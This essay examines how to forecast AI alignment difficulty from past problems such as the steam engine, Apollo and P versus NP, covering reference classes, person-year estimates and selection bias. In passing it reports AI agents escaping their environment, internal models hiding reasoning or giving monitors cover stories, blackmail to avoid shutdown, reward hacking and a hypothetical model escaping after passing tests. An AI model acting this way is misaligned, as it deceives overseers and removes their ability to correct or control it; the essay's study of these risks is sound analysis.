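# Estimating how hard AI alignment is from famous hard problems: selection effects and disputes over reference classes

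## Using past problems to judge how hard AI alignment is

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems, including those more capable than people, reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers disagree about how hard the problem is and how long it will take to solve. Nobody has yet aligned a system far more capable than its overseers, and many researchers therefore argue from the history of other hard problems. Common comparisons are the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, the open question in computer science of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.

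Some definitions of alignment are broader. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as the propensity of a model or system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects that such a target is not fixed. Values differ between groups and change over time, partly because of AI. Even a single user's "intention" can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, or an outcome the user would have endorsed afterwards. He concludes that AI safety is an ongoing challenge with no endpoint. Anyone who forecasts how long alignment will take has to answer this objection, because the forecast needs some outcome that counts as done.

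### Why the difficulty matters

The difficulty of alignment matters for deciding how much money to spend on it, whether to keep training stronger models, and which models to release. *How Hard a Problem Is Alignment* (2026), an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, estimates that the Apollo program cost roughly $200 billion in today's money and argues that clear evidence of an Apollo-sized problem would justify a dramatic increase in research funding. It also argues that clear evidence that alignment is more like P versus NP, or impossible, would make an enforced pause the only rational course. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a prominent critic of AI development, already wants all of it to stop until someone solves alignment.

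AI companies have also based their plans on how hard alignment might be. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) placed the difficulty of building safe advanced AI anywhere from "very easy to impossible" and described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing training techniques are mostly enough, and the main risks are misuse and economic disruption. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people cannot control a system broadly more capable than themselves and so must not build or deploy one; Anthropic's task would then be to gather the evidence and warn others. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) would make assessing the difficulty a central priority for any single project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at almost all cognitive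 tasks). The project would track, for example, whether remedies for deceptive behaviour keep working as models grow, and could halt if it found it was falling behind.

These questions became pressing in 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI had just paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in November and based on more than two dozen sources, reports that many staff no longer believe the strongest internal models can safely be released to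 the public. Some of them think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. They disagree at least partly about how long a fix would take, which matters because a company can hold a model back for some months but hardly for fifty years.

### The inside view and the outside view

A forecaster who takes the inside view reasons from the details of the case, such as the plan, the obstacles and the latest results. One who takes the outside view sets those details aside and forecasts from the record of similar cases. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the two terms. *Inside/Outside View* (2021), a LessWrong reference page, gives the example of someone who can get through 20% of a project per day and so expects to finish in five days. If they remember finishing every earlier project just before the deadline, and this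 deadline is 30 days away, the outside view suggests they will take nearly 30 days. The page also cites an experiment in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline on average but finished 1 day before. When asked about similar tasks in the past, they said they had usually finished 1 day before the deadline.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) is a good example of the inside view. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, considered the models of the time fairly well aligned and expected the hard part to come later. Once models do work too complex for people to follow, overseers can no longer check it directly. Heavy training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, may also produce systems that seek power and hide their aims. In early 2024 he gave this last route a 20–25% chance of being a catastrophic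 problem, and in late 2025 he still ranked it as the most worrying. He based these judgments on how training works, without using the history of other problems.

Estimates like his rest on evidence that changes quickly. Hubinger noted that the misaligned behaviour seen so far was easy to catch because the models wrote out their reasoning openly. A year later, Mills's sources described internal models that hide their reasoning or produce a cover story for the people monitoring them. Anthropic had warned in 2023 that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. If so, good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence about how later models will behave. People who have to rely on such evidence understandably look for precedents.

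A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to predict the outcome of a new case. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in the reference class. A prior is the probability a forecaster gives to a claim before considering the evidence specific to the case, and forecasters usually get it from a base rate.

### Kahneman's curriculum

The standard illustration comes from Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), and Yudkowsky's *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* (2007) reproduces the passage. In 1976 Kahneman was on a team writing a curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of good progress, he asked everyone to write down how many more months the team needed to complete a draft for the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked a teammate who was an expert in curriculum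 development to recall other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch, and to say how much longer they had needed from the same stage.

The expert replied that about 40% of those teams had eventually given up. He could think of none among the rest that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He said this team had no advantage over the others and was, if anything, slightly below average. The team dropped the subject, carried on, and finished about eight years later. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that schools rarely used the result.

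In the expert's reference class, 60% of projects were finished, none of them within 30 months. The group's most cautious guess was little more than a third of the time the fastest earlier project had taken. The expert already knew this record but relied on the inside view until someone asked the question differently. Kahneman and Lovallo blame a general habit of treating each problem as unique and anchoring predictions on plans and scenarios.

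A forecast starts from the base rate and is then adjusted for evidence about the particular case. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of the teams that eventually finish have half a draft after one year, compared with 40% of the teams that eventually quit. Out of 100 teams, 60 will finish, 48 of them with half a draft at one year, and 40 will quit, 16 of them with half a draft. A team with half a draft therefore has a 48 in 64, or 75%, chance of finishing, up from a prior of 60%. Kahneman's team was below average, which lowered its chance of finishing. He and Lovallo describe its chance of failure as even, which is roughly the result of starting with a 40% failure rate and raising it slightly for a below-average team.

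### The three steps of reference class forecasting

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. It has three steps:

1. Choose a reference class of similar past projects, broad enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in that class, using credible data on enough projects.
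3. Place the new project in that distribution.

In Flyvbjerg's data, rail projects overran their cost forecasts by 44.7% on average, with a standard deviation of 38.4 percentage points. The forecast for a rail line with a budget of £100 million should therefore start from an expected cost of about £145 million, with a wide range around it. The textbook chapter *The outside view* describes the simplest version of the method, which uses the class average as the forecast. In Flyvbjerg's version, the forecaster moves an existing estimate towards the class average and widens its range towards that of the class. The choice of class in step 1 strongly affects the result. Road projects overran by only 20.4% on average, so the same £100 million budget in the road class gives about £120 million. The two results differ by nearly a quarter of the original budget, even though the field has decades of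 records and fairly clear categories.

Flyvbjerg recommends the method most strongly for projects that are new to the organisation but use well-known technology. He concedes two limits, both of which apply to alignment: choosing the class gets harder when the technology itself is new, and a forecast from precedent may miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent.

### The argument in premises

Arguments about alignment from past problems mostly share one form:

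1. Alignment resembles problem X.
2. Problems like X took about so many years, or so much work.
3. Therefore alignment will probably take about as long, or as much work.

*How Hard a Problem Is Alignment* carefully compares the total labour that went into several past problems. It concludes that alignment looks harder than making steam engines safe, probably easier than Apollo or P versus NP, and perhaps 10–20% done. Most arguments of this kind are much shorter, often one sentence comparing alignment to one famous problem.

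Premise 1 depends on why someone chose X. Almost any two hard problems are alike in some respect, so a person who already expects alignment to be easy, or hopeless, can find a comparison to match. "Resembles" is also ambiguous, and someone can accept one reading of it while rejecting another. A commenter on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, another LessWrong essay, points out that "as hard as the steam engine" may mean that alignment needs the same total effort, or that its safety problems are of the same kind.

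Premise 2 can fail because of how the cases were collected. People remember P versus NP because it has stayed open for 55 years, but they have mostly forgotten the questions that were solved within months. On 24 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published AI proofs, about four hours apart, that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP (张, 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*). P versus NP is still open, so future lists of the field's great open problems will include it and leave out VP versus VNP, which will make the field look slower than it is. Selection can also make a task look easier than it is. If Kahneman's team had looked only at finished curricula, it would have learned that such projects take seven to ten years, but not that 40% of them never produced a curriculum.

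Premise 2 can also fail because of how the durations were measured. The steam engine took four years if one counts only Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot's work on the first steam-powered vehicle, which he built in 1769. It took 71 years if one starts from Thomas Savery's 1698 patent for a steam pump, and about two centuries if one counts from that patent until steam engines became reasonably safe, around 1900. Kahneman avoided this problem by asking how long it took to get from a comparable stage to a complete draft.

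The conclusion also assumes that research still moves at its past pace. A commenter on *How Hard a Problem Is Alignment* doubts this, arguing that better tools and faster sharing of results let a researcher achieve more in a year now than in the 1800s. The author replies that the 10% figure already allows for this, because it is based mostly on progress in the last five years or so.

This form of argument can support almost any outlook, depending on which problem is chosen as X. If X is the steam engine, one mark on a difficulty scale by the Anthropic researcher Chris Olah, Hubinger expects developers to be up to the challenge. But the same three-line argument can be used to justify a pause of unknown length if X is P versus NP. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* gives a pessimistic reading of even the steam engine comparison, because Cugnot forgot to put brakes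 on his steam vehicle and the builders of a superintelligent system may not get a second attempt. Forecasters call it reference class tennis when each side just answers the other's comparison with a new one.

To make a sounder estimate, a forecaster first decides what counts as solved and how to measure effort. The forecaster then lists past problems without favouring famous ones, and estimates how long they lasted from records that are incomplete because some are still open. The next step is to adjust for how long alignment has already been open and for whether past solution rates (the chance per year that someone solves a problem that is still open) still apply. The forecaster then has to choose between comparisons that give opposite answers, and test whether the method of choosing works on cases with known outcomes. Finally, the forecaster builds the prior for alignment and reports it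 as a range.

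## Deciding what counts as solved and how to measure effort

A forecast of how long alignment will take needs a starting date, an event that counts as solving it, and a unit for measuring the work. People who compare alignment to the steam engine or Apollo rarely state any of these, and changing one can make the forecast several times longer or shorter.

### Choosing the event

*Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* compares the hope of solving alignment to expecting a single paper titled "The Solution to Geopolitical Stability". Großmann similarly objects that alignment has no endpoint. Both objections hold when "solved" is left undefined. A forecaster can avoid them by defining it as an event that outsiders could observe, but researchers have chosen very different events.

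In 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to solve alignment for superintelligent systems. AXRP's podcast episode *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the plan, which was to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human ability and then use it to solve the rest. The first step could come much sooner than the second. Jan Leike, who co-led the team and later moved to Anthropic, now treats the first step as the goal for human researchers. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he argues that people only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves. He thought this was in sight, although aligning a superintelligence was still unsolved. Two months later Roger Dearnaley, an independent alignment researcher, guessed that the field was about 10% done. The two estimates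 are compatible because Dearnaley was measuring progress towards safe control of a superintelligence.

Leike's event is nearer but harder to recognise. A commenter on his post points out that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes. Copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, which might go unnoticed. A forecaster who uses this event also has to say what would show that the models deserve trust.

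How long a problem took to solve depends as much on the required level of safety as on the event chosen to mark the solution. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of commercial aviation, which now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. Deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by roughly a factor of 100. If the rate fell steadily, by about 9% a year, making flying safe took 25 years if the standard is a tenfold improvement and 50 if it is a hundredfold improvement. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, thinks companies must make AI systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. A millionfold improvement at aviation's pace would take 150 years.

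The required level may also rise over time. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models as better aligned than their predecessors, but not by enough to match the higher stakes that come with greater capability. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* ranks difficulty by the techniques needed to align a system. It places GPT-4 between levels 2 and 3, suggests that a successor might need level 5, and treats alignment as the task of keeping methods ahead of what the newest systems require. That task never ends, so a forecaster who wants a date has to specify in advance how capable the system will be.

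### Three meanings of "as hard as"

Someone who says that alignment is as hard as rocketry may mean that it needs the same total effort. Rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million person-years of full-time work. Alignment has had perhaps 10,000, or 0.3% of that, so on this reading nearly all the work is still to come, and the date when alignment is solved depends mostly on how quickly the field hires.

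They may instead mean that the obstacles are of the same kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and pessimistic alignment researcher, compares alignment to rocketry in this way in a talk summarised in *Why is AI alignment a hard problem?*. Rocket parts have to survive extreme acceleration and the vacuum of space, and an algorithm that works at low ability may likewise break at a smarter-than-human level. The comparison gives forecasters a reason to discount success in mild conditions, but they can't use it to estimate how many years alignment will take.

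Alignment may tolerate failure about as well as rocketry did. Apollo lost three of its 33 astronauts and landed on the Moon in six attempts out of seven, and people remember it as a triumph. But if a single alignment failure could be final, the field might spend as much as Apollo did and still fail with no chance to recover. In that case, it is more useful to forecast the probability of success than the date.

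### Olah's scale

The difficulty scale Chris Olah posted on Twitter has five levels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. Curves on the diagram show how likely different groups consider each level. *How Hard a Problem Is Alignment* describes the Anthropic curve as highest between the steam engine and Apollo, with a second peak around impossible. The labels don't specify which of the three meanings applies.

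Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) places alignment in the scale's trivial or steam-engine range if developers only have to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect. One example is reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring instead of doing the task. There is good evidence that developers can handle such problems. Leike reports that fairly simple additions to the training data cut one family of these problems, including blackmail to avoid being shut down, to essentially zero in Anthropic's tests from September 2025.

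Hubinger does not rule out Apollo-level difficulty because he thinks developers have so far faced only the easy versions of the main problems, while people can still check a model's work directly. He expects stronger models to adopt different personas, or characters. A weak model that misbehaves tends to imitate AI villains from fiction, which is easy to spot. Training a much stronger model may favour a persona based on the model's best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave, and that persona could hide its aims well. In early 2024 he gave misaligned personas a 10–15% chance of being a catastrophic problem.

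He used to give a 5–10% chance that pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, would by itself produce a catastrophically misaligned model, but now gives 1–5%. He doubts that alignment is as hard as P versus NP, though he thinks it could come close.

A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* disagrees that the hard parts are still untested, arguing that today's systems already show that intelligence need not look like ruthless optimisation. That is fair evidence against some older fears. However, Hubinger's steam-engine case requires misbehaviour to be easy to detect, and Mills's sources described internal models that hide their reasoning. If those reports are right, alignment no longer meets Hubinger's condition for the steam-engine case.

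Hubinger's argument is about the kind of obstacle and includes no estimate of total work, so we can't convert his position on the scale into a number of years.

### Estimating the person-years

*How Hard a Problem Is Alignment*, which Dearnaley posted on 11 March 2026, treats the scale as a measure of total effort. He asked language models, mainly Claude Opus 4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2, for Fermi estimates, rough calculations built from guessed quantities. The last column below shows his person-years divided by his calendar years.

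| Problem | What he counts | Calendar years | Person-years | Average number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | Safety work only, about 1700–1900 | 200 | 15,000–30,000 | 75–150 |
| Rocketry through Apollo | All work, 1903–1972 | 69 | 3.3–3.7 million | 48,000–54,000 |
| P versus NP | Research so far, since 1971 | 55, still open | 3,000–6,000 | 55–110 |
| Alignment | Research so far, since 2001 | 25, still open | 3,600–27,000 | 140–1,080 |

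The order of difficulty depends on whether we count calendar years or person-years. Steam-engine safety took almost three times as many calendar years as rocketry, but rocketry took at least 110 times as many person-years. P versus NP has been open more than twice as long as alignment, but may have had the least work of any problem in the table.

Olah's order matches neither column. Dearnaley guesses, by his own account arbitrarily, that P versus NP will take 6,000 to 60,000 person-years in total, about the same range as steam-engine safety and far below Apollo. He explains that beyond Apollo, the scale measures how much a problem depends on a new idea rather than how much work it takes. Money cannot buy such an idea because few people are able or willing to look for it. He says that anyone who puts alignment in that class has to believe that most current work will not help with superintelligence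 and that hardly anyone is working on the missing advance, and he doubts both. In most fields, safety comes from adding precautions and patching holes, and he expects alignment to resemble nuclear or air safety more than cryptography.

These figures are very rough. The seven estimates for alignment range from 3,500–7,900 to 12,000–26,000 person-years, and some do not overlap. The models' estimates differ mostly in how much they scale up an existing count of full-time safety researchers to include part-time and academic work. Dearnaley took the lowest and highest figures and added a little for research into how language models learn. The geometric mean of the two ends is about 10,000 person-years.

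An older head count supports the lower end. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* put the number of alignment researchers at about 300. If the field has always grown by 20% a year, roughly the rate Dearnaley uses, its total work to date is about six times its current yearly work, so 300 people imply 1,800 person-years. Just under four more years of growth at that rate would bring the total to 3,600. The upper figure of 27,000 could be right only if the count missed most of the people involved.

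Most of the steam-engine total comes from boiler inspectors, who account for 10,000 to 20,000 person-years, while the other rows of Dearnaley's table add up to only 2,600 to 9,500. Without the inspectors, alignment has probably already had as much work as steam-engine safety needed. The inspector figure is also doubtful. The note beside it is based on 500–1,500 inspectors over 45 years, which gives 22,500 to 67,500 person-years. The lower figure in the table could be right if there were far fewer inspectors for most of that time. Part of the gap between the steam and rocketry totals arises because the rocketry total covers all the engineering and the steam total covers only safety.

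### How far along each field was

Dearnaley then asks what the older fields had achieved after as much work as alignment has had. Steam-engine safety reached 3,600 person-years around 1870. Engineers had the safety valve and the first two laws of thermodynamics by then, but 75–88% of the work was still ahead. The total reached 10,000 in the 1880s, when the work was nearly done, and 27,000 sometime after 1895. Hardly anyone in alignment would say the field is almost finished, so he concludes that alignment is probably harder than steam-engine safety.

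Rocketry had taken 3,600 person-years of work by around 1945 and 27,000 by around 1954. In 1954 an American test missile could fly 200 miles, and most informed observers would have said a Moon landing was decades or generations away. The landing came 15 years later, after an enormous increase in spending. Dearnaley feels that alignment is further along than rocketry was then, partly because investors are already betting heavily that companies can build and control human-level AI. That is weak evidence, since investors can be wrong about whether companies can control it.

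His estimate that the field is 10% done, or perhaps 20% leaving out routine work, is a gut feeling, but it allows a rough total. If the 10,000 person-years spent so far are 10% of the work, the whole job takes 100,000. The full range of 3,600 to 27,000 person-years gives a total of 36,000 to 270,000. As he concludes, that is more than steam-engine safety took and much less than Apollo, but the result depends on the guess of 10%. If the field is only 1% done, the same calculation gives a million person-years.

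### Converting effort into calendar time

Converting an estimate in person-years to a date requires an assumption about how many people will work on the problem. If a problem needs 100,000 person-years in total and 10,000 are done, a field that has always grown by 20% a year now does about 1,670 person-years annually. The remaining 90,000 would take 54 years if the field stopped growing, about 13 if it kept growing at 20%, and about 7 if growth rose to 50%. AI systems that do alignment research would also change these figures.

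The calculation treats all person-years as interchangeable, which they aren't always. A thousand new researchers can run more tests on existing models, but they can't test how a superintelligence behaves before one exists, and most of them may not help if the field needs one unusual idea. Person-years are the best measure for work that can be divided among people, while calendar years suit work that has to wait for an insight, operating experience, or more capable models to study. Alignment probably involves both kinds of work, so a forecaster should make an estimate in each unit and be suspicious if the two differ widely.

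Arbital's *Difficulty of AI alignment* uses a third measure, how much longer a project takes to develop with safety work than without it. This measure is useful for decisions about competition because alignment could need relatively little work in total and still add two years to a project, which may be enough for a careless rival to finish first. Arbital argues that if the added time is long and many groups could build the system, careful developers would have to keep their work closed.

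### When the first serious error cannot be corrected

Even a correct estimate of total effort may give false comfort, Michael Dickens argues in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (January 2026). He asks the reader to imagine building Cugnot's vehicle in 1765, with only pumps and other simple devices to learn from, and dying if anything is wrong or missing, such as the brakes, which no earlier steam device had needed. In the AI version, developers align a model that is not quite dangerous and then scale it up. Their methods fail in ways they could easily fix, but the new model passes its tests and escapes before they get the chance. Dickens adds that developers might skip fairly easy safety work to beat a competitor. He puts the risk of extinction from misalignment at about 10% even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence.

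Several commenters on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* reply that Dickens has misread the scale. They take the steam-engine level to mean that developers can test and repair as they go, so a problem that demands a perfect first attempt belongs at a harder level. This reading is reasonable, but it does not make anyone safer, because someone who accepts Dickens's story should then just give the steam-engine level less probability.

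The more substantial reply is that AI develops gradually. Developers train many smaller systems before a larger one, so they can find faults while they are still survivable. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, quoted by Transformer, argues that alignment can fail many times without disaster because no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. New models need a lot of capital, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far followed a smooth trend. One commenter also objects that Dickens goes from saying a new catastrophic fault is possible at each step to saying it is likely.

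Invented figures show how much depends on that last point. Suppose ten generations of models separate today's systems from superintelligence. If each has a 1% chance of an uncorrectable disaster, the total risk is about 10%, but if each has a 20% chance, the total is 89%. Gradual progress is reassuring only if the risk per step is small, and the steps may not be equally risky. Transformer reports that Leike, Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, all expect the hardest problems once models clearly surpass people. A smooth record before that point is therefore weak evidence that models can pass it safely.

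Comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* raise a more basic disagreement. Vasco Grilo thinks the sudden arrival of an all-powerful system with alien values would contradict the whole history of technology, and gives it less than a 0.001% chance over ten years. Dickens answers that superintelligence would be autonomous in a way no earlier technology was, so we shouldn't rely too heavily on the outside view. Seth Herd suggests that optimists often ask whether people could solve alignment, while pessimists ask whether they will, taking haste and incompetence into account. The two sides can agree about the technical problem and still give very different probabilities, so anyone making an estimate has to specify which question it answers.

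### Choosing the start date

Alignment's apparent age also depends on the starting date chosen. Alan Turing alluded to the problem of switching off an intelligent machine in a 1951 radio talk, which makes alignment 75 years old. Dearnaley starts with Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 and gets 25 years. Hubinger and his co-authors first described the threat he considers most worrying in 2019, which gives 7 years. The field has concentrated on language models only since about 2023, which gives 3 years. The same history can therefore be used to argue that people have failed at alignment for 75 years or that serious work has barely begun.

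Person-years are much less sensitive to the start date, because few people worked on these problems early on. If alignment research has always grown by 20% a year, moving the start from 2001 to 2019 cuts its age by 72% but its total effort by only about 28%. For rocketry, starting with NASA in 1958 instead of 1903 shortens the history from 69 years to 14 but removes only about 3% of the work. The weakness of person-years, as the example of the boiler inspectors showed, is that someone has to decide whose work counts.

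A forecaster should use the same rule to date the start of every problem in the comparison. Dearnaley dates P versus NP from 1971, when Stephen Cook stated it precisely, but he dates steam-engine safety from the first ideas about steam power. Alignment is 75 years old if it began with the first ideas, which were Turing's, but much younger if it began with a precise statement of the problem. Some researchers would say that nobody has produced such a statement yet.

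## Listing past problems without favouring the famous ones

After deciding what counts as solved, a forecaster has to collect past problems and find out how long each one took. A list of whichever problems come to mind will usually contain too many long-lasting ones, because a problem that stays open has more chances to become well known.

### How a problem becomes famous

Before a problem can be listed, someone has to pose it and write it down. People could pose far more questions than anyone will ever record. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) gives the example of computing an absurdly distant digit of pi. He thinks the vast majority of possible questions don't deserve attention, in some cases because they are too easy or too impossible for anyone to learn much by trying. So the problems people record are usually ones that someone guessed were neither too easy nor too hard to be worth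 trying. How long a problem will actually stay unsolved can't affect this choice, because nobody knows it yet.

Once people start working on a problem, more of them hear of it the longer it stays open, because it collects failed attempts, partial results, surveys and sometimes prize money. A problem solved within a year may get one paper and then stop being discussed. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, posed thousands of problems before he died in 1996. UC San Diego's *Erdös' Problems on Graphs* quotes him as saying that many of his favourites had "thwarted the efforts of best mathematicians for many decades" and had often acquired a cash reward.

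People who later compile lists rely on this history. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, counts a cash prize as enough reason to include one. The encyclopedia article *Unsolved problems in mathematics* combines problems from earlier published lists, so any bias in those lists towards long-lasting problems carries over. P versus NP has been through several rounds of this selection by the time someone compares alignment to it.

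### How far fame can distort a list

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Take a population of 1,000 problems, of which 800 are easy and last 5 years on average, and 200 are hard and last 100 years on average. The durations follow an exponential distribution, which means that an open problem's chance of being solved in the coming year does not depend on how long it has already been open. The share still open after *t* years is e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average duration. After ten years:

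- e^(−10/5) = 13.5% of the easy problems are still open, so researchers have solved 692 and 108 remain.
- e^(−10/100) = 90.5% of the hard problems are still open, so researchers have solved 19 and 181 remain.

Of the 1,000 problems, 711 (71%) are solved within ten years and 289 last longer. Suppose that 1% of the problems solved within ten years become famous, along with 50% of the rest. That gives 7 famous problems that were solved within ten years and 145 that were not, so only about 5% of the famous problems were solved within ten years.

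The average duration is 24 years in the whole population and 71 years among the famous problems. The share of hard problems rises from 20% to 60%, and the median duration from just under 5 years to about 29. Dating every famous problem perfectly would not remove this sixfold overestimate of the median.

The 1% is a guess, so it is worth varying while keeping the 50% fixed:

| Chance that a quickly solved problem becomes famous | Famous problems solved within ten years | Other famous problems | Share of famous problems solved within ten years |
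|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7 | 145 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 7 | 145 | 5% |
| 5% | 36 | 145 | 20% |
| 10% | 71 | 145 | 33% |
| 25% | 178 | 145 | 55% |
| 50% | 355 | 145 | 71% |

The last column depends only on the ratio between the two chances. Even when long-lasting problems are five times as likely to become famous as quickly solved ones, as in the 10% row, the share of quick solutions is less than half its true value.

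If the forecaster knew the two chances, the correction would be simple. At 1% and 50%, each quickly solved problem on the list stands for 100 problems in the population, and each of the others stands for 2. Multiplying the 7 quickly solved problems by 100 and the 145 others by 2 recovers the original split, apart from rounding. In practice, the chances are unknown and the lists are short. A random selection of 20 famous problems from this population would contain about one quickly solved problem on average, and 38% of such selections would contain none. Reweighting can't correct those selections because they have no quickly solved problems to multiply by 100.

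### Evidence that people forget solved problems

According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Bloom started his website because he found it hard to keep track of which Erdős problems people had solved and which they had forgotten. At the end of October 2025, the site listed 685 of 1,105 problems as open. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Sawhney and Sellke (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to search the literature on every problem listed as open and found published solutions to ten.

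Some of these solutions were decades old. Erdős and two co-authors published problem #1043 in 1958. Christian Pommerenke settled it in 1961, but in a brief side comment between two theorems that even the reviewer of his paper overlooked. Anyone who trusted the site in 2025 would have recorded the problem as open for 67 years, although it was solved after three. The answer to #515, a problem from 1961, follows from a more general theorem in a 1984 paper whose authors mention neither Erdős nor his problem. As a graduate student, Sawhney himself spent some time on #490 and recommended it to other students as a beautiful problem before he found a solution published in 1976.

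In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind research agent on the 700 Erdős problems listed as open in December 2025 and found that eight already had solutions in the literature. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had answered one of them, #1089, though the paper's authors seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem. Erdős himself had resolved another, #333, in 1977. Feng and colleagues attribute the "open" labels to "obscurity rather than difficulty". They also find it highly plausible that people discovered some of the seemingly new answers long ago but never published them because they seemed unimportant.

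Bloom tells readers of the site not to assume that a problem marked unsolved is in fact unsolved. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* quotes his explanation that "open" only means he is personally unaware of a paper that solves the problem. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports a related warning from Tao that mathematicians never seriously studied many of the easier problems. A problem that has been listed for 50 years may therefore be one that nobody seriously tried to solve.

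It is hard to tell how common these errors are. The two searches each confirmed mistakes in only 1–2% of the problems listed as open. However, Scientific American reports that AI tools have helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October 2025, mostly through literature search. If more than half of those problems had already been solved, at least 7% of the "open" list was wrong. The figure may be higher, because searches cannot find unpublished solutions.

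Listing a quickly solved problem as still open distorts a set of durations twice, by removing a short one and adding a long one that never happened. The Erdős problems were posed by a celebrated mathematician and catalogued, so mathematicians have presumably lost track of more obscure problems even more often. But we can't use the Erdős cases to estimate whether a quickly solved problem has a 1% or 10% chance of becoming famous, because nobody has counted the quickly solved problems that never reached a list.

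People sometimes overlook a quickly solved problem even though it is on record. In 1900 David Hilbert published 23 problems. The third was whether one can always cut a solid with flat faces into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into any other such solid of equal volume. Hilbert expected the answer to be no, and his student Max Dehn proved it the same year. Dehn defined a quantity, based on a solid's edge lengths and the angles between its faces, that cutting and reassembling the solid doesn't change. It is zero for a cube but not for a regular tetrahedron, so one can't cut up either solid and reassemble it into the other.

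The problem may have been even easier than that suggests. *Hilbert's 3rd Problem and invariants of 3-manifolds* credits Raoul Bricard with the same answer in 1896, four years before Hilbert posed the problem. Mathematicians didn't fully establish that Bricard's question was equivalent to Hilbert's until around 1980.

People looking for an example of a hard problem seldom mention Hilbert's third problem and are much more likely to mention the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from the same list. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) records that the Riemann hypothesis was proved with the help of AI in November 2026. A forecaster who uses Hilbert's problems as a reference class has to count both problems.

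### Biases in the other direction

People also forget problems that researchers gave up on. Suppose someone poses all 1,000 problems in the example population at once, and a forecaster lists the famous ones 50 years later. By then 121 problems (12%) are still open. Under the 1% and 50% rule, 61 of the 152 famous problems (40%) are open. If researchers have abandoned and forgotten three-quarters of those 61, the forecaster's list shrinks to 106 problems. Of these, 15 (14%) are open, which is close to the true 12%.

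Forgetting the abandoned problems happened to correct the share still open, but it did almost nothing to correct the share solved within ten years. Only 7 of the 106 problems on the shorter list (7%) were solved that quickly, compared with 71% in the population. A forecaster therefore has to check whether the two biases cancel for the particular number the forecast will use.

Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* studies conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. Bergal suggests that people may remember an old conjecture better if someone eventually solved it. A solution gives textbooks a theorem to teach and a name to attach to it. Bergal also suspects that especially hard conjectures are more notable, which would bias the sample in the opposite direction, but doesn't estimate the size of either effect.

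Other problems only get a name once someone has solved them. An engineer may notice a difficulty, remove it, and describe both in the same report. Steam-engine safety, as Roger Dearnaley counts it, is a label applied afterwards to two centuries of separate improvements. Failures never get a name this way, so the record makes success look more certain than it was. The length of time assigned to each problem also becomes arbitrary. In mathematics the answer can even come before the question. Feng and colleagues mention that an example Marshall Hall published in 1947 disproves Erdős problem #707, which Erdős posed decades later.

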